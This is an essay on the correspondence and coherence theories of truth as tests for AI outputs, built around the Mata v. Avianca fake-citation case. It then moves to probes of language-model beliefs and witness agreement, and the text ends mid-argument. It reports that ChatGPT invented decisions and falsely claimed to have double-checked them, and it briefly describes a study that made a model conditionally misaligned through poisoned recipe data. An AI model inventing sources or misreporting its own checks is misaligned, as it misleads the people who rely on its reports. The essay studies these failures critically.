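# Coherence and Correspondence as Criteria for the Truth of AI Outputs

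## What coherence and correspondence ask of a statement

Philosophers have two long-standing accounts of what makes a statement true. On the correspondence theory, a statement is true when things are as it describes them. On the coherence theory, it is true when it fits together with other statements, in a sense that needs to be defined. Each theory also suggests a way to check a text. A reader can compare the text with the thing it describes, or check whether it is consistent with itself and with other texts. People who check AI outputs do both, often without noticing which one they are doing. The difference mattered a good deal in a 2023 New York court case.

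### The invented decisions in Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty, gives passengers two years to sue, so Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed legal authority for his argument that Avianca's bankruptcy in 2020 had paused the two-year limit. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he turned to the chatbot ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine".

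Judge P. Kevin Castel described what followed in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 2023. Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and it did so without citing any cases. When he asked for cases, and then for more, it supplied them. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, printed at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter. A colleague signed the brief that cited it but had read none of the decisions. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them. The judge could not find them either and ordered copies. Mata's lawyers submitted excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written.

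Schwartz asked the chatbot whether Varghese was a real case. According to the transcript in the AI Incident Database, it answered yes. When he asked for its source, it replied that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial legal databases. It gave similar assurances about the other decisions. It is unclear when he asked, because his accounts differ. In his *Affidavit* (2023), Schwartz swore in May that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", as if he had relied on the answers. In June he declared that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, and that the answers confirmed his suspicion that the chatbot wrote without regard for the truth. Castel counted the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

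In the actual reports, page 1339 of that volume falls inside a different decision, *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different court. The docket number on "Varghese" belongs to a case against the US Attorney General. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the ruling was not authentic and that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. "Varghese" cited four decisions that do not exist and two that use the names of real decisions on other matters. Another invented decision, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cited itself as precedent. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

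In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison singled out ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked. ChatGPT had no way of doing that. It produced a likely continuation of the conversation, and people who are asked whether they are sure are likely to say yes.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the case as the first high-profile one of its kind. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material an AI system made up. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in May 2026. By 17 November 2026 it had passed 2,000, according to Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Most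 of these decisions concern people who represent themselves, but more than 800 concern licensed lawyers. The count does not measure how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because Charlotin mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, which leaves out fakes that nobody caught. Some of the growth must also come from wider use of AI and from judges who now know to look.

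### Correspondence

A correspondence theorist, and probably most people, would say that "the Eleventh Circuit decided Varghese in 2019" is false because no such decision happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), the modern correspondence theory took shape around 1910 in the work of the British philosophers G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell. In a more recent version, a fact is a thing in the world with parts, such as the singer Samuel Ramey and the property of singing. The proposition that Ramey sings is true because this fact exists and the proposition has matching parts in matching positions. If Ramey does not dance, no fact matches the proposition that he dances, so that proposition is false.

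Negative statements are harder for the correspondence theory to explain. Castel found that another of the decisions, "Miller v. United Airlines", does not exist. His finding is true, but no obvious fact matches the structure of a sentence about something missing. Some philosophers accept negative facts, while others prefer a less direct relation between negative statements and ordinary facts. Critics have long complained that nobody has fully explained correspondence. These disputes leave intact the theory's core claim that truth is a relation between the content of a statement and the world.

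A test of correspondence should specify which facts a statement is compared with. A lawyer who cites a decision claims that it exists, that it supports the point and that later courts have not overturned it. Hicks pairs each claim with its own check. A citation lookup shows whether the decision exists, but only a careful reading shows whether it supports the point. For later history, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks what has since happened to a decision. An output can pass one of these checks and fail the next. "Varghese" cited *In re Rimstat* with the correct name, volume and page. That decision is real, but it concerns sanctions for misconduct by lawyers and has nothing to do with bankruptcy stays.

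Looking up a citation tests correspondence, even though it compares one text with another, because the text is what the statement is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* notes that even for a correspondence theorist, the truth conditions of a proposition about propositions are themselves propositions. For Varghese, the relevant facts were the pages of the Federal Reporter, not ChatGPT's further remarks about the case. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, now offers a connector that lets some AI assistants look up decisions in CourtListener, its database of court records. An assistant that uses it may give word for word the same reply as ChatGPT did in 2023, but with far better grounds.

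### Coherence and its three strengths

Coherence theorists deny that truth is a relation to the world in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines their theory as the view that the true propositions are exactly those that cohere with a certain set of other propositions. A coherence theorist must specify both the set and what it means to cohere with it. Some take the set to be the largest consistent set of propositions that people now believe. Hilary Putnam took it to be what people would believe once inquiry had reached its limit, and some idealists seem to have meant the beliefs of an omniscient being.

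The coherence theory comes from idealism. Idealists take reality to be something like a system of beliefs, so in their view there is no separate world for beliefs to correspond to. Few philosophers are idealists now, and critics since Russell have objected that falsehoods can cohere with one another as well as truths can.

The weakest form of the relation is logical consistency, which means that the statement contradicts nothing in the set. Consistency cannot be enough for truth. If a set contains only Mata's allegation that a cart struck his left knee, "the cart was carrying coffee" and "the cart was carrying no coffee" are each consistent with it, but they cannot both be true. The same problem arises whenever a set *S* leaves a statement *p* open, because *S* is then consistent with *p* and also with not-*p*.

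Entailment is stronger. A set of statements entails another statement if the members of the set cannot all be true while that statement is false (some coherence theorists allow a looser relation). Mata's brief needed an argument of this kind. Suppose that the time limit stops running when an airline files for bankruptcy, and that Avianca filed in May 2020, less than nine months after the flight. Then the time limit stopped running with more than a year left. This argument is valid, but its first premise had little support except decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and an argument can be valid even when a premise is false.

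The third form is mutual explanatory support, which the British philosopher F. H. Bradley defended in 1914. Suppose a flight attendant reports a runaway cart, a clinic records a bruised left knee the next morning, and a passenger in the row behind remembers a shout. None of these entails the others, but a single accident would explain all three, and anyone who rejects one has to explain the rest some other way. This is roughly what people mean when they say an account "hangs together", and such accounts are persuasive. Schwartz told the court that the invented decisions had case captions, judges from the right courts, and detailed facts and analysis "that sounded authentic".

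The fake opinions would have done badly, though, if anyone had read them closely for coherence. "Varghese" begins with Susan Varghese suing over the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes the case of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Anish files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy but is later, without explanation, in Chapter 13 bankruptcy. Castel thought the opening passages alone would have shown that the opinion was fake. This counts in favour of coherence as a check, since a lawyer without a database could have caught the fake by reading it.

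"Miller" was harder to fault for incoherence, because the lawyers submitted only two introductory paragraphs and a fabrication that short can be perfectly consistent. Castel relied on facts outside the text to identify its errors. There is no public record of the 1992 United Airlines bankruptcy it mentions, and its docket number and Federal Reporter page both belong to other cases.

### What truth is and how people test it

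The statement that Varghese existed was false on 1 March 2023, when the lawyers filed their brief. Nobody on Avianca's side had searched for the case yet, and the search that later failed did not make the statement false. The search was a test of truth, a fallible way of finding out whether the statement was true. Schwartz testified that when he could not find the case, he supposed it might be unpublished or hard to access, which would be the right explanation for some genuine decisions. Here, the other decision printed on the cited page and the clerk's statement ruled that explanation out.

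The American philosopher Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that because coherence with our beliefs is the test of truth, truth cannot consist in correspondence to objective facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning: if truth did consist in correspondence, nothing would guarantee that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matched the facts, so coherence would not be a test of truth.

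Nicholas Rescher answered that this argument works only if a test has to be infallible. If coherence is a good but fallible test, some false beliefs will pass it, and that is no problem for a correspondence theorist. His answer looks decisive against this particular argument, since we rely on fallible tests for nearly everything.

A more durable argument for the coherence theory came from some of the logical positivists, including Carl Hempel and Otto Neurath, who held that we can never get outside our beliefs to compare them with bare facts. This argument has some force. Even the judge who opens the Federal Reporter ends up with a belief about what is on the page, and he trusts it partly because it fits with his other beliefs about books and courts. But the argument is about what we can know, and a statement may correspond to the facts even if nobody can step outside their beliefs to confirm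 it. Donald Davidson went further and argued that coherence with a set of beliefs is a good indication of correspondence, so we can know that our statements correspond to the facts.

Someone who thinks that truth is correspondence can still use coherence as evidence, but contradiction is stronger evidence of falsehood than agreement is of truth. If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, and we can know this without checking either against the world, though the contradiction alone doesn't show which one. If they agree, both may still be false, and how much the agreement is worth depends on how it came about. For example, "Varghese" agreed about bankruptcy stays with the "Zicherman" decision it quoted, but the same program had made up both.

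Deflationists reject the question that the two theories answer, because they think truth has no deeper nature to analyse. In their view, saying "it is true that Varghese exists" says little more than "Varghese exists". But deflationists need tests for truth as much as anyone else, so whether they are right makes very little difference to how AI outputs are checked in practice.

### Samples, answer keys and the word "coherent"

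A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is more complicated to test than a book because it can answer the same question differently each time. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program draws one of them, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The answers vary because of this draw, and each one is called a sample. In May 2023, Willison asked ChatGPT for a complete summary of Varghese. He sometimes got a realistic fake summary and sometimes an apology that it could find no information about the case.

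A setting called temperature governs the draw. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. Researchers often sample many answers to the same question. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it ordinary questions and sampled 100 answers to each at temperature 1. When the prompt was "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, their term for the harmful behaviour they were looking for, so a tester who took a single answer would have missed the problem more than 90% of the time.

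Testers usually mark answers against an answer key, a file that records the answer to each question. Dubiński and colleagues also ran the fish-trained model on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a published test of truthfulness, and found it as accurate as the original GPT-4o. Accuracy here means the share of questions on which the model's choice matched the key. People in the field often call the key "ground truth", although it is only somebody's record of the facts and can be wrong. Marking tests whether an output matches the key, not whether the key matches the facts, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong wherever the key has a mistake.

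"Coherent" has at least three meanings in AI work, and one of them, readability, has almost nothing to do with philosophy. Researchers who alter a model often want to know whether it still writes intelligible prose, so they have a second model, the judge, score its answers for coherence. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, inherited a prompt for this from an earlier project on model personalities. The prompt excluded factual correctness from the score but required "no hallucinations" (claims the model has made up) for the top mark. A judge cannot follow both instructions, and a low score might mean either garbled prose or a false claim. Razdan and Balamurugan wrote a new prompt, for scoring "independently of factual accuracy", and had another model rescore all 960 answers. It gave 872 of them full marks.

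Some of those answers responded to questions about things that do not exist, such as the "Quantium X7 processor". Under the new prompt, a well-organised description of that processor can score 100 out of 100, and so can a well-organised statement that it does not exist. This is appropriate for a measure of readability, and becomes a problem only when a reader takes a high coherence score as a sign of truth.

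In its second meaning, which is close to the philosophers' notion, coherence means that an answer does not contradict itself. A readable answer can still contradict itself. Each passage of "Varghese" could pass at a glance for legal prose, but the plaintiff changed halfway through.

The third meaning is stability across samples. If a model answers a question 100 times and gives its most common answer 60 times, its self-consistency on that question is 60%. The judge in Razdan and Balamurugan's study was slightly unstable. It scored 195 pairs of answers in which both the question and the answer text were identical. Because it ran at temperature 0, one would expect identical scores within each pair, but the scores differed in two pairs, by 10 and 20 points.

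Schwartz asked ChatGPT about Varghese twice, and both times it answered that the case was real. This was in effect an informal test of stability. It was weak even for that purpose, because the second reply came in a conversation that already contained the first.

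## A consistent falsehood: Russell's objection and the replies to it

The objection that falsehoods can cohere as well as truths goes back to a 1907 paper by Bertrand Russell, largely reprinted in *Philosophical Essays* (1910). Russell was answering *The Nature of Truth* (1906), by the British idealist Harold Joachim. Joachim held that only the whole truth is entirely true, and that a single statement, even "2 + 2 = 4", is only partly true because it leaves out its relations to everything else.

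Russell asked how this view could account for error. If every statement is partly true, a mistake cannot lie in what someone states, so Joachim placed it in the speaker's confidence that the statement is true without qualification. Russell's example was William Stubbs, a respectable Anglican bishop. By Joachim's standard, a man who says with full confidence that Stubbs wore episcopal gaiters has made an error, but a philosopher who says that Stubbs was hanged for murder has not, as long as he remembers that such truths are only partial. Russell added that the standard would be useless to a jury, because either verdict would be right if the jurors remembered the theory and wrong if they forgot it.

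Joachim could answer that nobody who held his theory would say Stubbs was hanged, since the claim conflicts with known facts and would not fit into the coherent whole. Russell anticipated this answer. He replied that to say the claim conflicts with known facts is to say that it is inconsistent with something true. The answer therefore relies on the ordinary notion of truth to decide which statements belong in the whole, but truth is what the theory was supposed to explain. Without that notion, someone could assemble a coherent whole from false statements, "as in a good novel", and the claim about Stubbs could be one of them.

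Building such a whole takes patience but no special skill. We can start with everything people believe about Stubbs and add that he was hanged for murder. This contradicts the belief that he died of natural causes, so we replace that belief with beliefs about a victim and a trial. The church's records now conflict with the story, so we suppose that his colleagues falsified them to avoid a scandal. This removes the conflict and adds some mutual support, since the scandal explains the forgery, which in turn explains the records. Other conflicts will turn up, and we can remove them in the same way.

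"Stubbs was hanged" coheres with the novel, and "Stubbs was not hanged" coheres with the set of statements people believe. If coherence with some set or other were enough for truth, a statement and its negation would both be true. Crispin Wright's *Truth: A Traditional Debate Reviewed* (1998) restates the objection as a dilemma for any definition of coherence. If a fiction can meet the definition, meeting it is not enough for truth. If no fiction can meet it, the definition must include some condition beyond the relations among statements, and Russell suggested that the only condition available is truth in the ordinary sense.

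Joachim's condition was that only one whole counts, that of an ideally complete experience, which human knowledge never reaches. Russell thought "experience" was ambiguous. In one sense, anyone can experience Stubbs's hanging by picturing it, much as readers picture the events of a novel without believing them. Experience in this sense doesn't rule *N* out. To rule it out, experience has to mean finding out that particular things are so, and then the theory again relies on the notion of truth it was meant to replace.

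Russell added a separate objection in 1912, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the logic objection. Two statements cohere only if they don't contradict each other, so coherence presupposes the law of non-contradiction, and coherentists then have trouble explaining what makes that law true. A coherentist can reply that the law, like any other truth, is true because it coheres with our other beliefs, including the belief that people can reason and communicate, which they could not do without some such law. This seems a fair reply, and the 1912 objection has weakened the theory much less than Russell's example of the bishop.

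### Which set of statements counts

To answer Russell, a coherentist needs a reason to prefer *S* to *N* that does not already appeal to the facts. Size and simplicity don't provide one, because two incompatible sets can be equally large or equally simple. Fit with observation doesn't either if it only means fit with the observation reports in the set, because a novelist can invent those reports.

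One could also give up the search for a single right set. Wright describes a relativist who says that the hanging is true relative to *N* and false relative to *S*, and that what we call the truth is just the system we happen to have adopted. The law of non-contradiction then holds within each system but doesn't apply across systems, though few people will accept this for a question like whether a man was hanged.

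The best reply to Russell's objection is that coherence theorists meant coherence with a set of statements that people believe, or at least hold to be true, rather than with any set one could write down. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Russell's example, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set of statements, and "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another. Nobody believes the first set, so by this standard the statement that she was hanged is false. The reply therefore works against Russell's original example.

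In 1989 Ralph Walker objected that this reply relies on the claim that people believe *S*, and he asked what makes that claim true. If the answer is that people also believe that they believe *S*, the same question arises about that belief, and so on without end. *N*, the set in which Jane Austen was hanged, can also include "people believe that Jane Austen was hanged" and remain coherent. The obvious way to stop the regress is to say that people do believe *S* as a matter of fact, but then a fact, rather than coherence, makes at least one statement true.

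Wright reached a similar result by asking how the theory can allow for statements that are true but might have been false. Whether a statement coheres with a given set depends only on their contents, so if it coheres with *S*, it does so in every possible world. Yet Stubbs, who was not hanged, might have been. The coherentist can allow for this only by saying that a different set might have counted instead of *S*. But coherence can't account for the contingent fact that *S* counts, because "*S* is the set that counts" coheres with *S* and "*N* is the set that counts" coheres with *N*, whichever of them people believe. Wright imagines a Martian who receives summaries of both systems, each including the statement that most human beings believe that system. The Martian could never find out which one we believe by comparing the two for coherence.

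James Young, a coherentist who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the theory, replies to Walker that coherentists can admit there is a fact about which set people believe. They need only deny that this fact is the truth condition of the statement "people believe *S*". In their view, that statement is true, like any other, because it coheres with *S*. Young also regards the regress as harmless, since correspondence theorists have one too. If *p* is true because it corresponds to the facts, then "*p* corresponds to the facts" is true because it corresponds to the facts, and so on indefinitely.

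Young's answer clears the theory of contradicting itself but creates another difficulty. On his account, the fact that people believe *S* determines which set counts, and so which statements about bishops and novelists are true, but it does not make "people believe *S*" true. A correspondence theorist will ask why not, since making that one statement true seems easier than determining the truth of all the others. Young can answer only if he has an independent argument that facts never make statements true.

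Coherentists who prefer an ideal set of beliefs to the actual one face a different problem, which Wright mentions in a note. Suppose a statement is true if someone with a maximally coherent and comprehensive set of beliefs would believe it. "Nobody has a maximally coherent and comprehensive set of beliefs" is surely true. But someone with such a set would hardly believe that nobody had one, so the definition gives the wrong answer.

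### From the test of truth to its nature

The independent arguments mostly start from the way people find things out. Blanshard's depends on the claim that coherence is *the* test of truth. *Coherence as a Test for Truth* (Stern, 2004) recounts his defense of that claim. Blanshard pointed out that nobody can check a statement about the past by looking, so people check how much else they would have to give up if it were false. Observation of the present can mislead too, and scientists accept an observation that conflicts with their other beliefs only if rejecting that kind of evidence would force them to give up more. Blanshard thought that an ordinary person asked to defend even "2 + 2 = 4", which seems to need no support, would say that giving it up would mean giving up all of arithmetic.

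Rescher replies that a test may be fallible, but this defeats the inference from coherence as the test of truth to coherence as the nature of truth, because "test" has to mean the same thing throughout. Nothing Blanshard said about memory or science shows that coherence is a test that never fails. Coherence may well be a test that usually works, but it can be one even if truth is correspondence. A pregnancy test, for example, can be wrong and still be a test, and no one concludes from its usefulness that being pregnant consists in getting a positive result.

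As early as 1934, the British philosopher A. C. Ewing was inclined to accept coherence as the criterion of truth but rejected it as an account of what truth is.

In 1908 G. F. Stout objected that unless we can recognise some truths directly, coherence as a test of truth would be "like a lever without a fulcrum". Bradley replied in 1909 that perception and memory do supply beliefs, but any of them may be wrong, and because they conflict we have to choose among them. Stern gives the example of someone who looks out of the window, believes that it is raining, and later decides that the drops were midges. Perception supplied both the first belief and the beliefs that overturned it. Bradley accepted the implication that perceptual judgements are never more than probable, writing "certainly that is my contention". He therefore agreed with Stout that coherence needs material from outside itself,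 and disagreed only about whether that material has to be certain.

Neurath and Hempel argue that nobody can step outside their beliefs, so all anyone can establish about a statement is whether it fits with other beliefs. Critics of coherence theories of knowledge reject this conclusion because they think experience itself can justify a belief. A correspondence theorist who accepts it can conclude that some truths may be unknowable.

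Neurath and Hempel had a way to get from what people can know to what is true. According to Young (1991), in *Coherence, Anti-Realism and the Vienna Circle*, they also relied on a verification theory of meaning, which implies that no statement can be true unless someone could have grounds for it. If coherence with other beliefs is the only such ground, then no statement can be true unless coherence could support it. Young considers this a strong argument, and it is certainly better than one that appeals only to what we can know. But it depends mostly on the verification theory, so it gives someone who doubts that theory no reason to give up correspondence.

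Young later defended a related argument. He proposed that the conditions that make a statement true are those under which speakers make a practice of asserting it. Speakers can follow such a practice only if they can recognise when the conditions hold, and if they cannot step outside their beliefs, they can recognise only that the statement coheres with those beliefs. The first step is doubtful. People who see wet streets in the morning assert that it rained last night, but they mean something about the night, and they would withdraw the assertion if they learned that a street-cleaning lorry had passed.

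### Truths that no belief reaches

According to the transcendence objection, at least one truth coheres with no set of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on November 17th, 1807". It seems that either she did or she wrote some other number. But no statement about the exact number coheres with anything anyone believes, and it is safe to assume that none ever will. If truth never went beyond what our beliefs can support, some questions that seem to have answers, such as how many sentences she wrote that day, would have none.

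Even people who had taken inquiry as far as it can go would not know how many sentences Austen wrote on a given day in 1807. An omniscient being would know, so a coherentist who means coherence with such a being's beliefs can ignore this objection. Other coherentists have to give up the principle that every statement is either true or false.

Coherentists reply that the objection begs the question, because it assumes that a statement can be true without cohering with anyone's beliefs, which they deny and have argued against. This is fair as a point about debate, since repeating that Austen must have written some number of sentences does not refute someone who has given reasons to think otherwise. But those reasons, described in the last few paragraphs, are no more secure than the belief about Austen. The coherentist is also left in an odd position. "She wrote some definite number of sentences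 that day" coheres very well with what we believe about writing and counting, so the coherentist must accept it as true while holding that no statement giving the number is true.

Colin McGinn argued in 2002 that coherentism leads to idealism. On the coherence theory, "snow falls from the sky" is true if and only if the belief that snow falls coheres with other beliefs. The sentence is also true if and only if snow falls. So snow falls if and only if the belief that it falls coheres with other beliefs, which seems to make the weather depend on belief. Coherentists reply that McGinn has assumed that falling snow makes the sentence true. This answers the charge that beliefs produce snow, but it doesn't refute the combined statement, which McGinn can derive without any premise about what makes the sentence true.

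### Whether anyone held the theory

The coherence theory has drawn many objections, but perhaps almost nobody believed it. In *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?*, Stewart Candlish and Nic Damnjanovic trace the theory's name to Russell's 1907 paper. Joachim had written that the essence of truth is coherence but did not speak of a "coherence theory". Bradley's word was "system", and he took up "coherence" only after Stout had applied it to him.

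Candlish and Damnjanovic think Bradley and Joachim held an identity theory, on which a judgement is fully true only if it is the same thing as reality. For Bradley, reality is one undivided whole, and every judgement distorts it by cutting it into pieces. Even a single judgement about everything would fall short, because it would still be a description. The idealists associated truth with coherence because they thought reality was coherent. They did not believe in separate truths, so a theory on which each statement is true because of its relations to other statements would have made no sense to them. By describing their view as one about sets of statements, Russell in effect created the theory he refuted. The refutation succeeded so well that some twenty years later Frank Ramsey called the theory "very easy to reduce to absurdity".

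In *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth*, the same two philosophers argue that none of the people usually listed as coherence theorists held the textbook view, and that it may be impossible to find anyone who did. This probably goes too far, since Young has defended a version in which the set consists of what people now believe. Their reading of Bradley has a good deal of support. Stern reports that specialists now generally agree that coherence was not Bradley's theory of truth, and Stern thinks Bradley and Blanshard were defending coherence as a way of deciding what to believe.

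### Coherence as a reason for belief

Most philosophers who now call themselves coherentists have a theory of justification, or of when someone has good reason to believe something. Many of them think that truth is correspondence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* introduces their view with a student, Lucy, who believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam. Her reasons are other beliefs, such as that she has prepared well. Those beliefs need reasons too, and it seems that the chain must go on forever, stop at a belief that needs no support, or return to her belief about the exam. In 1985 Laurence BonJour rejected the picture of a chain. He proposed that justification applies first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a sufficiently coherent system justifies the beliefs in it.

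Russell's bishop example recurs here in two objections. The isolation objection is that coherence concerns how beliefs relate to one another, so a system could be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world. The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system could have equally coherent alternatives that are incompatible with it. If coherence were sufficient for justification, a person who believed *N* would be as well justified as a person who believed *S*.

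A better definition of coherence does not help much, because a careful crime writer could invent a story that does well on all three of the following definitions. Ewing required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the rest, which almost no real set of beliefs would satisfy. C. I. Lewis required only that each belief be more probable given the rest. Suppose that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and that he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. None of these follows from the other two, but each is more likely given the others, so the set is coherent in Lewis's sense. BonJour measured coherence by the number and strength of the inferences connecting the beliefs, and subtracted for unexplained anomalies and for clusters of beliefs with little connection to the rest.

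So nearly every influential coherentist has favored some beliefs because of where they come from. Lewis began with "supposed facts asserted", such as the reports of witnesses or of memory. BonJour relied on "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, the kind that simply occur to a person who looks out of a window. Paul Thagard, who models coherence on a computer as the satisfaction of many constraints at once, gives observation statements some acceptability of their own. In all these theories *S* has an advantage over *N*, because people arrived at parts of *S*, but no part of *N*, by looking and listening.

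Rescher's version shows most clearly how consistency and plausibility each help to select what is true. He starts with truth-candidates, statements that have something in their favour. Suppose a pamphlet states that Stubbs was hanged, a doctor's certificate gives an illness as the cause of death, and a prison register implies that no bishop was ever hanged. These candidates cannot all be true. Rescher's method first finds every consistent group to which no other candidate can be added without contradiction. Here there are two, the pamphlet alone and the certificate together with the register. Consistency can't decide between them, so the method selects the more plausible group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Rescher's notion of plausibility has no obvious connection with coherence in the traditional sense.

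Many philosophers classify such theories as weak foundationalism, the view that coherence cannot justify beliefs on its own but can strengthen beliefs that already have some support. That seems the right lesson from the two objections, and BonJour eventually gave up coherentism for foundationalism. Weak foundationalism leaves open how much initial support beliefs need and how much agreement can add to it, which are questions about probability.

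### Accuracy and coherence in the beliefs of a language model

Philosophers who study language models have also encountered Russell's objection. They want to know whether a model has anything that deserves to be called belief and, if so, how to find out what it believes. One method uses a probe, a small separate program that takes some of the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence and is meant to detect from them whether the model treats the sentence as true. It is hard to know whether the probe has detected this or something else that resembles it.

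*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements, which a model can meet to varying degrees. Two are that the same representation works across different subjects and that the model uses it in producing text. The other two are accuracy and coherence. Accuracy means that the apparent beliefs a probe finds are mostly true on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. Coherence means that the model's apparent beliefs are close to consistent, that its degrees of belief roughly obey the laws of probability, and that rewording a statement without changing its meaning does not change the result. If a probe finds that a model believes the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also find that the model believes the dog is to the left of the cup.

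Neither is enough alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell selected probes for accuracy, and the probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. The probes had picked up a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. More varied data would fix that fault, but a deeper one would remain. Testing for accuracy requires sentences whose truth is well settled, and for such sentences "true" and "accepted by the scientific community" will nearly always coincide.

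One can test a model's coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd, so a model that gives each possibility a probability of 90% must be wrong about at least one of them. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues built a method around this kind of coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein object that too many properties other than truth pass the same test, such as being true in some other possible world. In a world where Stubbs was hanged, "Stubbs was hanged" is true, its negation is false, and both combine with other sentences as logic requires. A probe that tracked truth in that world would be perfectly coherent but wrong about whether Stubbs was hanged in ours.

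It is less obvious why a language model *ought* to be coherent. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that people ought to be because they are trying to represent the world, which contains no contradictions. But a model trained only to predict text from the internet would be doing its job if it reproduced the constant contradictions in that text. On the paper's view, the demand for coherence applies once developers have trained a model further to give truthful answers, because its internal states then have truth as their standard and inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. This reverses Blanshard's order, since coherence matters here because truth does. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that people who rate a model's answers during this training reward what they believe to be true.

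They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. A tester asks the model whether *p* is true, adds up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of saying yes, and divides by the total for yes and no together. If a model gave 60% to yes, 20% to no and 20% to evasions, its degree of belief in *p* would be 60/80, or 75%. Coherence then requires its degree of belief in not-*p* to be 25%, which the tester can check by asking the opposite question.

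Models do not meet this standard exactly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models' reported degrees of belief broke basic rules of probability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence either, but treats approximate coherence as enough for the theory to be useful. It also proposes measuring how stable a belief is within a model's wider system of beliefs, separately from whether the belief is correct.

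Some critics have gone further and argued that models are too incoherent to have beliefs at all, because a different framing of the same problem can lead them to contradictory actions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict what it will do in new decision problems. It did for highly capable models, and the probabilities these models stated were fairly good measures of their beliefs. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a stated probability can help predict what a model will do next even if it doesn't fit exactly with the model's other stated probabilities. Beliefs can also help predict a model's behaviour without being true. An observer who knew that a model believed Stubbs was hanged could predict its answers about him quite well.

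## Witnesses who agree: when agreement is evidence of truth

In 1946, C. I. Lewis defended weak foundationalism with an example about several witnesses who are not very reliable but independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, and the story may have been improbable beforehand. But a witness who was not telling the truth could have told any of a vast number of false stories, so several such witnesses would tell the same one only by a remarkable coincidence. Lewis compared this to drawing a marble from a very large collection several times and getting the only white one every time. Witnesses who are telling the truth would agree without any coincidence, so the agreement makes the story highly probable.

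In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Erik Olsson (2002) discusses two conditions that Lewis attached to this argument. The witnesses must speak independently, since agreement among unreliable reporters isn't evidence of truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". Each report must also have some credibility of its own, however slight. Lewis applied the same conditions to memory, his main interest. Something I seem to remember from the age of five may deserve little trust, but it can become highly probable if enough other recollections fit with it.

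In 1985 BonJour accepted Lewis's independence condition but rejected his credibility condition. He wrote that Lewis's own example showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He thought that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. BonJour needed this result because in his coherentist theory agreement has to create credibility as well as increase it.

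### Why worthless reports stay worthless

Let A be the claim that John was at the scene of a robbery. E₁ is the first witness's report that he was, and E₂ is the second witness's report of the same thing. P(A | E₁) stands for the probability of A given that the first witness made that report. The usual way to express independence is a pair of equations called conditional independence:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

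P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A)

In words, once we know whether John was there, learning what the first witness said doesn't further help us predict what the second will say. The reports can still be related. Olsson points out that after hearing one fairly reliable witness, we should expect the next to agree, because the first report makes it more likely that John was there. Conditional independence allows the reports to be connected through whether John was there, but rules out any other connection, such as a conversation between the witnesses.

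BonJour's idea that a single report has no individual credibility becomes:

P(A | E₁) = P(A)

P(A | E₂) = P(A)

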